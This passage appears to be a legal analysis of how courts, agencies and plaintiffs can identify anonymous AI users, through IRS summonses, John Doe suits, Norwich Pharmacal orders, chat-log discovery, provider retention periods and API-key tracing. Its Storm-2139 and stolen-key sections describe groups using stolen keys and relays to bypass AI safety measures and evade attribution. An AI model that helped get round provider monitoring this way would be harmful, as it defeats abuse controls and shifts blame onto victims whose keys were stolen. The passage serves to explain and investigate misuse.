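The court treated the records as the modern equivalent of the cheques and deposit slips in *Miller*, the 1976 bank records case. Harper had voluntarily given the information to Coinbase, whose terms warned that it might disclose data to law enforcement. He argued that a bitcoin account reveals more than a bank account, because anyone who connects a name to a bitcoin address can see that address's whole history on a public ledger. The judges accepted that the ledger makes this possible but rejected his conclusion, reasoning that he had chosen a convenient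 intermediary when he could have traded directly with other people and kept more privacy.

Harper also objected that the IRS summons covered thousands of people, whereas *Miller* concerned one suspect. The First Circuit answered that one customer's expectation of privacy does not grow because the government is asking about others too. That makes sense as doctrine, but it means the size of a demand doesn't help a customer show that there was a search. The court also held that Harper had no right to advance notice, and that he could not use the general statute for challenging agency decisions because a summons is only a preliminary step.

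Harper asked the Supreme Court to reconsider *Miller*. The Court refused without explanation on 30 June 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court slaps down challenge to IRS summons for Coinbase user data* (2025). The refusal sets no precedent, so *Harper* binds only the federal courts in the First Circuit, which covers most of New England and Puerto Rico.

A year later, *Chatrie*, the phone location case, undercut part of the First Circuit's reasoning in *Harper*. The First Circuit had stressed that bitcoin users opt in to each transaction, but the U.S. Supreme Court gave that kind of choice little weight. The majority still described bank records as different in kind from location data, and much less revealing. Justice Gorsuch asked why bank records count as "truly shared" if location data does not, and got no clear answer. The First Circuit would probably decide *Harper* the same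 way today.

For AI accounts, it matters who created the record. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2025) describes Harper's data as financial records "created and maintained" by the exchange. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to IRS summons* (2025), by contrast, presents the question as one about records the customer owns by contract. *Harper* fits an AI provider's invoices and the list of payments on an account well, because the provider creates them, but it is much weaker support for a government demand for prompts, which the user writes.

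### Unreported income from reselling AI access

The IRS could use its existing summons power against people who sell access to AI models and hide the income. Suppose several hundred Americans buy API access in bulk, resell it to users in countries the provider does not serve, and take payment in cryptocurrency. The IRS might ask a court to approve a summons requiring the provider to identify every US customer who spent more than $50,000 on API access in 2025.

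That summons would probably fail. Most customers who spend that much are ordinary software firms, and heavy spending doesn't indicate whether they pay their taxes. The IRS would do better to investigate some known resellers first, as it did with the metal suppliers, and then summon the online marketplace where they advertise. The marketplace's sellers all engage in the relevant activity, and its records would show their sales, while the AI provider's records would show only what the resellers spent.

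The IRS might not need a judge's approval. In *Tiffany Fine Arts v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court held that when the IRS is investigating a known taxpayer, an ordinary summons can also require the names of that taxpayer's clients, as long as the names are relevant to the investigation. If the marketplace were under audit for hiding commissions, the IRS could use an ordinary summons to demand its list of sellers.

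A John Doe summons to an AI provider would also yield less than the one to Coinbase. If the Stored Communications Act covers the provider, the IRS can use the summons to obtain only subscriber information, such as names and card numbers. The IRS could then ask the bank that issued each card for records of the reseller's deposits.

A John Doe summons would not help the Ohio detective. The fraudster probably owes tax on the pensioners' money, because the United States taxes income from crime. But the IRS requires that the summons be used to investigate tax liability, so the agency could not use it as a pretext for finding swindlers. Gathering information for research can be only a secondary purpose.

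### A class summons for AI misuse

Congress would have to pass a new statute before an agency could demand the names of a whole class of suspected AI misusers. If Congress copied section 7609(f) and replaced tax offences with computer crime, an agency could ask a judge to approve a summons for the name of every customer whose account a provider's detector had flagged for writing malicious software.

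Suppose the provider has one million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers, and the detector catches 99 percent of misusers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 misusers and 9,999 of the other 999,900 customers. The agency would receive 10,098 names, and fewer than one in a hundred would belong to a misuser.

The list would be about two-thirds as long as the Coinbase list, but far less justified. Even the trade association that the IRS gives as an example of an improper target had a non-compliance rate of 6 percent. For 50 percent of the flagged customers to be actual misusers, with no other evidence used to select them, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one innocent customer in 10,000.

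A second criterion can make a large difference if few innocent customers meet it. The table adds such a criterion to the detector and assumes that 90 percent of flagged misusers meet it.

| Accounts the agency asks for | Misusers named | Innocent customers named | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Flagged, and paid with a prepaid card (as do 20% of the innocent customers flagged) | 89 | 2,000 | 4% |
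| Flagged, and active within an hour of three known attacks (as are 1% of the innocent customers flagged) | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| The same, if 10% of the innocent customers flagged were active at those times | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |

Filtering by prepaid card removes four-fifths of the innocent customers, but the list is still nearly useless. Filtering by the timing of known attacks works much better, though it misses ten more misusers. The last row shows how easily that gain can disappear. Security staff who respond to an attack may paste the malicious code into a chatbot to find out what it does. The detector flags them for the code, and the timing filter also selects them because they are online during the attack to fight it.

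The second criterion in the Coinbase case was the $20,000 threshold, which suited the purpose because people who trade more are more likely to owe tax. Volume is a poor guide to most AI misuse, because a swindler may need a model to write only a few letters, while the heaviest users are mostly businesses. A volume threshold would work better against someone who copies a model, since that takes a huge number of prompts.

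Congress also could not authorize what the Fourth Amendment forbids. A court might well require a warrant for a list of flagged customers because, like a list of everyone who entered a particular prompt, it reveals content. A statute that defined the class by payment details and connection times alone would be more likely to be upheld, but those records identify misusers less reliably without the detector.

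A judge could at least require evidence of the error rate before the provider disclosed any names. The provider's staff could review a random sample of 160 flagged accounts, the same as the number of university donors in the IRS's example. If the accounts were flagged by the detector alone, the staff should expect to find one or two misusers, whereas 140 of the 160 donors had overvalued their gifts.

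## Civil suits against unnamed defendants

The pensioners in the Ohio fraud can sue the swindler for their money without waiting for the detective or knowing the swindler's name. They can file a complaint against "John Doe" and ask the court to let them find out who he is. Through a John Doe suit, a private person or a company can get much the same account records that a prosecutor gets with a grand jury subpoena. The plaintiff needs a legal claim rather than a suspected crime, and has to pay for the investigation.

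### From "John Doe" to a name

The complaint describes the defendant by whatever the plaintiff knows, such as an email address, a forum alias or a website. In federal court, Rule 26(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally bars the parties from demanding evidence until they have met to plan the case, which is impossible when the defendant is unknown. The plaintiff therefore asks the judge for early discovery, and most judges grant it for "good cause", which usually means a plausible claim and a narrow request.

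The plaintiff's lawyer can then subpoena the intermediaries, often one after another. A forum may have only the poster's email address and IP address. The IP address identifies an internet provider, which has a subscriber's name. If that provider is a cable company, federal law requires a court order and notice to the subscriber, and many other companies have a policy of notifying users. The user can hire a lawyer and ask the court to quash the subpoena while remaining "Doe". If the court refuses, the plaintiff gets the name and amends the complaint.

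A company suing unnamed hackers can file its complaint and get permission for discovery before the defendants hear of the suit. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a public notice to five unnamed defendants, lists the filing dates for a suit in Miami over two families of malicious software. Microsoft filed a sealed complaint on 10 June 2026. The next day the judge granted expedited discovery, issued a temporary restraining order and allowed Microsoft to serve the defendants electronically. Microsoft published the notice on 24 June, and the defendants had 21 days from service to answer.

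Electronic service is harder to justify when the defendants are abroad. An appeals court required service by mail in a case about "Baby Shark" merchandise. In February 2026 a Manhattan judge nevertheless accepted electronic service in Google's suit against an alleged phishing group in China (Brush, 2026, *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight*).

A plaintiff who wants a ChatGPT user's name has to meet OpenAI's conditions for civil requests. The company accepts subpoenas from the state court in Santa Clara or the federal court for Northern California, and subpoenas from other states once a California court has endorsed them. A federal plaintiff elsewhere might dispute this, because under Rule 45 the court hearing the case issues the subpoena, which can be served anywhere in the country. A more serious difficulty is that OpenAI may be unable to find an account from a name,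 phone number, street address or network address alone. It suggests providing an email address, so a plaintiff with only a forum post would first have to seek one from the forum.

The disclosed name may be false or belong to the wrong person. In another Microsoft suit in May 2026, a New York judge described defendants who had used shell companies and forged government IDs to get past identity checks, according to internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026). In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced a download to a man who ran an adult care home, where other people could use the internet connection. The Ninth Circuit held that being the registered subscriber was not enough to make him a plausible infringer.

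Delay can also defeat the claim. Many states allow only a year to sue for defamation, and several federal appeals courts hold that not knowing a defendant's name isn't the kind of "mistake" a plaintiff may correct after the deadline. A plaintiff who sues "Doe" a month before the deadline and learns the name two months later may be too late to add it.

### How strong the plaintiff's case must be

An anonymous critic can be harmed by being identified even if the lawsuit then fails. An employer might sue over a rude post, learn which employee wrote it, drop the suit and dismiss the employee. Many courts therefore require more than good cause to identify someone who is being sued over what they said.

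The best-known test comes from a New Jersey appeals court's decision in *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001). Dendrite, a software company, sued several people over posts about it on a Yahoo message board. One of them had claimed that the company changed its accounting to make its earnings look better. The court required a plaintiff in this position to:

- try to notify the anonymous poster, for instance on the same message board, and allow time for an objection;
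- identify the exact statements at issue;
- state a valid legal claim and produce evidence for each element of it.

The judge must then weigh the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of the plaintiff's case and the need for the name. The court denied Dendrite the name because the company had not shown that the posts harmed it.

The Delaware Supreme Court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). Patrick Cahill, a town councilman, wanted to identify a blogger who had written of his "mental deterioration" and called him paranoid. The trial judge ordered disclosure because Cahill was suing in good faith. The Supreme Court reversed the order and required plaintiffs to produce enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, a request to end a case before trial because the evidence is too weak. Plaintiffs don't have to prove what only the defendant knows, such as whether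 a poster realized that a statement was false. The court kept the notice requirement but dropped the separate weighing of interests, which it considered unnecessary once a plaintiff had met the evidence requirement. Cahill lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the insults as statements of fact.

Copyright owners face a lighter test, which judges developed in suits over music file sharing. Under *Sony Music v. Does 1–40* (2004), which the federal appeals court in New York later adopted, the judge considers whether the owner has made a concrete showing of infringement, how specific the request is, whether there is another way to get the name, how much the owner needs it, and how much privacy the user could expect. The owner usually gets the name, since sharing a song involves little expression.

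Suppose a forum user called RiverWatcher posts an article, drafted with a chatbot, alleging that a town councillor took $5,000 from a builder in return for a vote. The article includes a portrait of the councillor, who owns and has registered the copyright in the photograph. RiverWatcher works for the town and would probably lose the job if named. The councillor sues and subpoenas the forum.

| Test | If the councillor files only a complaint | If the councillor adds a sworn denial of the bribe |
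|---|---|---|
| Good faith, as the Delaware trial judge applied it | Gets the name | Gets the name |
| *Cahill* | Doesn't get it, for lack of evidence | Probably gets it |
| *Dendrite* | Doesn't get it, for lack of evidence | Uncertain, because the judge also weighs the risk to RiverWatcher's job and the value of criticizing an official |
| Copyright test, for a claim about the photograph | Probably gets the name by attaching the registration and the post | The denial makes no difference |

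As the table shows, much depends on which claim the councillor chooses. A sworn denial is easy to provide, so *Cahill* protects a poster mainly against plaintiffs who won't swear to their case. Under *Dendrite*, a judge can protect RiverWatcher even if the councillor swears to the denial, but the outcome is harder to predict. The councillor can avoid both tests by suing over the photograph, unless the judge notices that the real dispute is about the article.

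### Copyright subpoenas without a lawsuit

Under 17 U.S.C. § 512(h), a copyright owner can, without suing, ask the clerk of a federal district court for a subpoena that requires a service provider to identify an alleged infringer. The owner submits a copy of a takedown notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that the name will be used only to protect copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena without a judge's review.

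Courts have limited this shortcut to companies that store the material. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the recording industry could not use it to make Verizon name customers who shared music from their own computers. A valid takedown notice must identify something the provider can remove, and Verizon had only carried the data. The Eighth Circuit agreed in 2005, and the Ninth Circuit did in 2025. The councillor could therefore use the subpoena against the forum but not against RiverWatcher's internet provider.

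An AI provider stores users' chats, so a copyright owner could argue that it hosts any infringing image in them. But the takedown notice must also include the image's location, and an outsider can't see private chats. The subpoena is more likely to work against the website where someone has posted the image.

The user can still object on First Amendment grounds. In 2020, Bayside Advisory used a § 512(h) subpoena to try to identify the Twitter user @CallMeMoneyBags, who had posted photographs while mocking a private equity billionaire. Judge Vince Chhabria quashed the subpoena in 2022. He considered the posts a fair use of the photographs, and found that the user's interest in anonymity outweighed Bayside's interest in identifying the user. RiverWatcher could make the same argument, but would first have to learn of the subpoena and find a lawyer.

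### Norwich Pharmacal orders in England

Under English law, a victim can ask a court to order disclosure from the intermediary before suing anyone. The order gets its name from *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1973). Norwich Pharmacal owned a patent on a chemical used in animal feed and could see from official figures that others were importing it, but customs officers would not identify the importers. The House of Lords ordered them to. Lord Reid reasoned that someone who innocently gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, and so facilitates it, has a duty to help the victim by naming the wrongdoer.

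The applicant must show that a wrong was at least arguably committed, that they need the information to act on it, and that the respondent was mixed up in the wrong and probably has the information. Being a mere witness is not enough. The judge then decides whether disclosure would be proportionate. In a 2012 case about resold rugby tickets, the UK Supreme Court listed the strength of the claim and the privacy of the people named among the relevant factors. The applicant normally pays the respondent's costs.

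An arguable wrong is easier to establish early in a case than the showing *Cahill* requires, but the judge also assesses proportionality, which resembles the last step of *Dendrite*. Whether a court would order disclosure of RiverWatcher's identity would be about as hard to predict in London as in New Jersey.

The victim of an AI-made image should have little trouble meeting the "mixed up" requirement, because the provider's model made the picture. That is a much more direct contribution than the customs officers made in Norwich Pharmacal. Some American states also allow discovery before a suit is filed to identify the defendant. Ohio's Civil Rule 34(D), for example, lets a person with a potential claim petition for it.

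### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft has tried a John Doe suit against people who misused an AI model. In July 2024 it discovered that someone was using customers' secret keys to make prohibited images with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it rents out OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group stole keys from several customers, including firms in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to generate thousands of harmful images, among them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Some members allegedly supplied software and a relay server for reaching the service with stolen keys, and others used these tools. Because the keys were stolen, they led Microsoft to the customers they belonged to rather than the people making the images.

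On 19 December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. It brought claims under federal laws on computer intrusion, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, and two claims under Virginia law. The copyright claim was for bypassing technical locks, for which the law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 per act. Microsoft later alleged at least 2,500 acts, for which damages would total between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

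These claims concern access to Microsoft's computers, not the defendants' speech, so tests such as *Dendrite* were a poor fit. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, the court let Microsoft seize a website and redirect the site's traffic to the company's investigators. The court also granted expedited discovery. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

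Publicity about the suit then gave Microsoft information that it could not have obtained by subpoena. Members of the group discussed the suit online and speculated about who the Does were, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. Some posted personal details about Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers to blame someone else. One correspondent, quoted in CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*, insisted that the people Microsoft was suing "don't even sell anything" and pointed to a rival operation.

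Microsoft submitted the amended complaint on 27 February 2025, 70 days after the original.

| Person | Apparent location | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia, originally Doe 1 | Iran | Controlled the image software and stolen keys |
| Doe 2, no longer a defendant | Illinois | Had access to the relay software |
| Doe 3, alias "Sekrit" | Austria | Linked to a website in the network |
| Ricky Yuen | Hong Kong | Ran a version of the relay aimed at Google's cloud service |
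| Alan Krysiak | Britain | Had relay software and stolen credentials |
| Phát Phùng Tấn | Vietnam | Had relay software and stolen credentials |
| Does 4–7, known by four aliases | Not given | Made harmful images |
| Does 8–10 | Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark | Got access but apparently made no prohibited images |

To avoid complications if prosecutors brought a criminal case, Microsoft dropped its claims against Doe 2 "without prejudice", meaning it can sue again. Microsoft said publicly that it had also identified someone in Florida and was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

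It is hard to tell how much subpoenas contributed to the identifications, because Microsoft attributes them to "investigation and discovery" without separating the two. A screenshot it published shows an anonymous poster claiming that "Fiz", Yadegarnia's alias, had leaked his first name on programming websites. Another post links to a LinkedIn profile. The group also kept code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so the company may already have had some account records.

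CyberScoop reported that Microsoft's original complaint placed the three suppliers of the service outside the United States. If that summary is accurate, discovery corrected at least one mistake. Doe 2, one of the first three defendants and the person Microsoft connects with the relay software, turned out to live in Illinois.

Microsoft publicly named four alleged suppliers, but the four users accused of making the harmful images remained identified only by aliases. Suppliers have to maintain code and attract customers, which leaves traces over months, while a user can reach the model through someone else's relay and then disappear.

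#### Why Virginia?

None of the named defendants lives in Virginia, so Microsoft had to explain why a court there had jurisdiction over them. The group used .org and .net web addresses, and the operators of both domains have their headquarters in Reston, Virginia. The group also copied the generated images to a rented Amazon computer in the state. Microsoft argued that the defendants were sophisticated enough to know they were relying on equipment in Virginia.

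The argument from domain names is too broad, because it would allow anyone in the world with a .org website to be sued in Virginia. It is especially weak for the address where the group shared its software. That address was a page on Rentry, a public site for posting text, and the group hadn't chosen the site's domain. The Amazon computer is a better connection to Virginia, since the allegedly unlawful images passed through it.

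Microsoft also had a fallback in Rule 4(k)(2), which lets a federal court count a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country if no single state's courts could hear the case. This is the most convincing ground for jurisdiction because the defendants allegedly broke into an American company's service with American customers' keys. The rule covers only federal claims, but those make up most of the complaint.

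#### What happened afterwards

The suit has produced no publicly reported judgment or arrest. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, credits the suit with seizing domains and cutting off the group's revenue. Its entries for two phishing operations also report arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 and prison sentences in Egypt in February 2026. Microsoft would have had good reason to mention any similar results against Storm-2139, although charges could be under seal.

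A suit against unnamed defendants can end in a default judgment. In 2021 Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall granted Microsoft one against two defendants who were still unidentified, and made a temporary injunction permanent (DeArcy Hall (2021), in *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*). Such a judgment helps a company that wants to keep control of seized websites, but it would do little for a celebrity shown in one of the images, who would want the person who made them to pay or to stop.

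### What the victim of a sexual deepfake must show

Suppose a teacher finds a sexual image of herself, made with AI, on an anonymous social media account. She first needs a law that lets her sue. Since 2022, federal law has allowed suits over intimate images disclosed without consent, but Congress had real images in mind, and it is doubtful that the law covers synthetic ones. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would give victims a claim specifically for sexual forgeries. Several states already provide such a claim. California's Civil Code § 1708.86 lets victims sue someone who creates a sexually explicit fake and intentionally discloses it, if that person knows or should know that the person shown didn't consent.

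Her evidence would be a copy of the post and a sworn statement that she is the person shown, that the image is fake and that she never agreed to it. She can also describe the harm, for instance if pupils have seen it. That should satisfy *Cahill*, because she knows all of this herself and doesn't have to prove what the poster was thinking. She would probably pass the weighing step in *Dendrite* too, because a sexual forgery of a private person contributes little to public debate and she can't sue without the poster's name.

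Using copyright law may be quicker if the image was made from a selfie. The person who took the selfie owns the copyright and doesn't have to register it before sending a takedown notice, so she could ask a court clerk for a § 512(h) subpoena to the platform. If a friend took the photograph, the friend would usually own the copyright and have to make the request.

A subpoena to the platform identifies whoever posted the image, who may not be the person who made it. To find the maker, the plaintiff needs to know which company's model produced the image. Some providers embed a label in their images, as Microsoft did with images from Azure. But Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139's tools could remove it, and a label that identifies the company doesn't show which account was used to make the image.

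She would then have to persuade the AI provider to search for the image, or give the provider an email address obtained from the platform. The provider may have deleted the evidence by then. Microsoft normally stores Azure OpenAI prompts and images for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to its complaint, and some approved customers can switch that storage off. The subpoena to the platform can by itself take longer than a month. Her lawyer should therefore ask the AI provider on the first day to preserve its records, although a letter from a private lawyer may not oblige it to.

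Even a successful search would give her only account records, since the SCA bars private litigants from obtaining prompts. If the maker and the poster are different people, a maker who kept the image private might not be liable to her under a law like California's, which requires that the defendant disclosed the image. In England, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made creating such an image without consent a crime, which gives a victim there a clearer wrong to cite when applying for a Norwich Pharmacal order.

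Technology companies with their own investigators filed most of the known John Doe suits of 2026, including Microsoft's cases over malware and Google's over phishing. A victim may find it easier to sue the AI company, whose name and address are public. Ashley St. Clair, for example, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexual images that users had made of her with Grok.

### Twenty million chats without names

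A plaintiff who sues an AI company can also demand evidence from the company's files, including users' conversations. The copyright case against OpenAI combines 16 lawsuits by The New York Times, other newspapers and authors, according to National Law Review. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT conversations to see how often the model reproduced their work, and had no interest in who the users were.

The plaintiffs in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* first raised the deletion of ChatGPT's output logs with the court in January 2025 (Wang, 2025). In May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted. For several months, these included chats that users had deleted themselves.

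In July the news organizations asked the court to make OpenAI produce a large sample of user conversations. The 20 million conversations eventually at issue were a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample was at most about 0.2 percent of them.

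Wang ordered production on 7 November 2025. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, by the plaintiffs' own admission, more than 99.99 percent of the chats had nothing to do with their claims. That leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant chats out of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search for those and hand them over.

OpenAI argues that its use of the plaintiffs' articles was fair, and ordinary chats can help show what people use ChatGPT for and whether it replaces a newspaper. A sample of only suspicious chats also could not show how rare they are. The percentage is therefore less damaging to the plaintiffs than it sounds. But they could have learned much of this from a smaller sample. With 200,000 random chats, they could have estimated the common uses of ChatGPT very precisely, though they would have found only about 20 relevant conversations.

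Wang refused to reconsider in December. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she held OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk once it had removed identifying details and a protective order restricted who could see the chats. On 5 January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for the relevant chats. Stein was reviewing a magistrate's decision for clear error, so his ruling doesn't mean he would have ordered the same thing.

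Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had asked or notified the users. It also counted 20 million users, but the order covered 20 million conversations, and one person may have written several. The complaint about notice is fair, because under *Dendrite* RiverWatcher would get a warning and a chance to object before a forum disclosed one email address, while the ChatGPT users got neither before lawyers received their conversations. The court relied on the removal of names, although chat logs are hard to anonymize.

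In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, which predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop the model from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

A deepfake victim who sued an AI provider could try to identify the user responsible by asking the provider to search its logs for her image and produce the subscriber information for the matching account. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) would permit this disclosure, and her request would expose far fewer people than the newspapers' request for millions of anonymous chats. The provider might still object that the user deserves notice first, and a judge who follows *Dendrite* would probably agree.

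## Tracing an API key to a person

If a deepfake victim persuades an AI provider to search its logs, even a match may not identify the person who made the image. If the image was generated through the API, the matching account belongs to an API customer, often a business with thousands of its own users. An investigator then has to trace the logged request to the API key used to send it, then to the billing account, the customer's application and the end user.

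Suppose the swindler in the Ohio case used a letter-writing app that runs on a rented model. In response to a warrant, the AI provider finds the grandchild letter in a reply it sent at 2:14 a.m. on 9 March. The log entry includes the time, the model, the length of the request and the API key. It may also include a network address, but that address probably belongs to the app's server, not the swindler's laptop.

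A firm may have dozens of keys, one for each product or programmer, so the detective should ask who created this one and when. The key leads to a billing account, which gives her the name of the firm behind the app and the card it pays with. She then has to serve the firm, whose database may show which user asked for a letter at 2:14. If the firm has only an email address and a network address for that user, she also has to serve an email company and an internet provider.

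A missing record at any point can end the search. If she needs five records and has an 80 percent chance of finding each, her chance of reaching a person is about 33 percent. Delay makes the last records the hardest to get, because she doesn't know whom to serve next until the previous company answers. If the provider, the firm and the email company take two weeks each, six weeks pass before she can ask the internet provider who was using an address on 9 March. No general US law requires any of these companies to keep such records for a set time.

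### How long companies keep prompts

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default. The logs can include prompts, replies and the results of OpenAI's misuse filters. OpenAI may keep them longer if required by law, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Saved conversations and uploaded files generally stay until the customer deletes them.

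Anthropic's published terms are harder to reconcile. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days. *API and data retention* says it doesn't keep them by default, except for certain powerful models. Ordinary traffic may therefore already be gone when an investigator requests it. If a filter flags a conversation, however, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the filter's scores for up to seven. Once the text is deleted, the company could still confirm that an account had set off a filter but could not show what the user wrote.

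The powerful models are the Fable and Mythos models, which Anthropic has released since June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires their prompts and replies to be kept for at least 30 days, because some misuse is visible only across many requests.

Customers can also use many of these models through a cloud company, which may then hold the evidence. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's Bedrock service keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but only flagged traffic to most OpenAI models. Amazon does not share this material with the model's maker, so an investigator seeking a Bedrock customer's Claude prompts would have to serve the warrant on Amazon rather than Anthropic.

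InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would get access to what Bedrock customers typed into its newest models. AWS's *Data retention* now describes the setting that allowed this as legacy and states that Amazon doesn't share customers' content with model providers. Amazon's customers can also use a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic handles the data. An investigator who knows only that a suspect used "Claude on Amazon" may have to ask both companies.

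| Service | Ordinary prompts and replies | Flagged material | Whom to serve for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | OpenAI |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | Not kept | Suspected child abuse images | The API customer |
| Anthropic API, older models | 30 days at most | Up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Up to 2 years | Anthropic |
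| Anthropic API, zero retention | Not kept | Up to 2 years | The API customer, or Anthropic for flagged text |
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Not kept | Suspected child abuse images | The API customer |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Amazon |

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider deletes prompts and outputs once it has answered the API request. OpenAI grants these contracts only to customers it has approved, and it can withdraw a model from a contract if it needs to investigate a severe risk. The contract doesn't cover account details, usage statistics or billing information, which OpenAI puts in a separate category, so a subpoena can still produce the customer's name and card details.

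Zero data retention is spreading to the most capable models, largely because business customers want it. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed its retention requirement in September after companies complained that they couldn't use the models with sensitive data. Eligible customers can now use the Fable models without retention for a limited time. Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

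OpenAI is testing something similar. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated systems that look for misuse across many requests while the text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI staff learn only the category and severity of a suspected problem. An investigator could get that warning from OpenAI but would have to get the text from the customer. This should work if the customer is the firm behind the letter-writing app, but a swindler who is himself the customer would control the only readable copy.

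### Codes for end users

AI providers encourage developers to label each request with a code for the end user who made it. OpenAI calls this code a safety identifier and can use it to block one person instead of the developer's whole account. Developers don't have to send it. OpenAI tells them to use a hash of the user's email address or internal ID. A hash is a string computed from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can run the calculation backwards. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a code for the session.

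If the request at 2:14 carried such a code, the detective can give the code to the firm, which can look up the user. She can also use it to find the app's other requests from the same person. Without a code, the firm has to match the request by its time and text. An app that sends five requests a second sends 300 in a minute, so a rough time is not enough.

An investigator can sometimes check whether a suspect is the user without asking the firm. If she knows that the firm hashes email addresses by a standard method without adding a secret, she can hash the suspect's address and compare the result with the user's identifier. Anyone with a list of 100 million leaked addresses could do the same for every address, and a laptop that computes a million hashes a second would finish in under two minutes. A random code protects the user better, because only the firm can match it to a person. Vercel's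 *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* lets developers use either a hashed email address or a random code.

The detective would probably need a section 2703(d) order, not just a subpoena, to get the code from the AI provider, because the app's user isn't the provider's subscriber.

Companies that route requests between apps and AI providers make matching harder. One of them, OpenRouter, uses the developer's code to compute a new hash and never forwards the original code. If a developer sends no code, all of its users share one identity in the AI provider's records.

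Anthropic's equivalent can contain far more. An API customer can use the tool described in Anthropic's *Create User Profile* to record an end user's name, country and sign-up date. The customer can also state that the profile belongs to a company to which it resells access. All the details are optional, and Anthropic does not verify them, according to its *User Profiles*. A swindler who gave the letter-writing app a false name would appear under that name in Anthropic's records.

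### Stolen keys

The chain can also lead to the wrong person if the key was stolen. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who stole AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. In a separate case, a lone activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys.

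Anthropic lists "cover" among the benefits of a stolen key, because the provider's records attribute the attacker's activity to the key's owner. A subpoena for the account behind the attack on the French retailer would have identified the owner of the stolen key, who was also a victim. Microsoft had the same problem with the stolen keys in its suit over Azure images.

If the provider logs where requests come from, an investigator can often tell whether a key's owner or a thief misused it. A florist's customer service bot normally sends requests about bouquets from the same few servers. If someone uses its key from an address in another country to probe a retailer's network, the key was probably stolen. The investigator can then try to trace that address.

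The key's owner is also likely to help, because they paid for the thief's usage. The owner can show how the key leaked and may be able to consent to releasing the prompts, depending on how a court classifies the provider under the Stored Communications Act. The thief would struggle to object on constitutional grounds, since courts have generally found that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in stolen property.

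Time is short, however. If the thief used the key for 21 days and the provider deletes prompts after 30, the earliest prompts will be deleted nine days after the misuse ends. On the day the owner reports the theft, police should ask the provider to preserve its records.

### Resellers and untraceable payments

A reseller buys access to a model and sells it to others, sometimes against the provider's rules. Anthropic found that one account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account details would have led an investigator to the relay. The application described work at a state-associated laboratory, so it revealed much more about this user than the account did.

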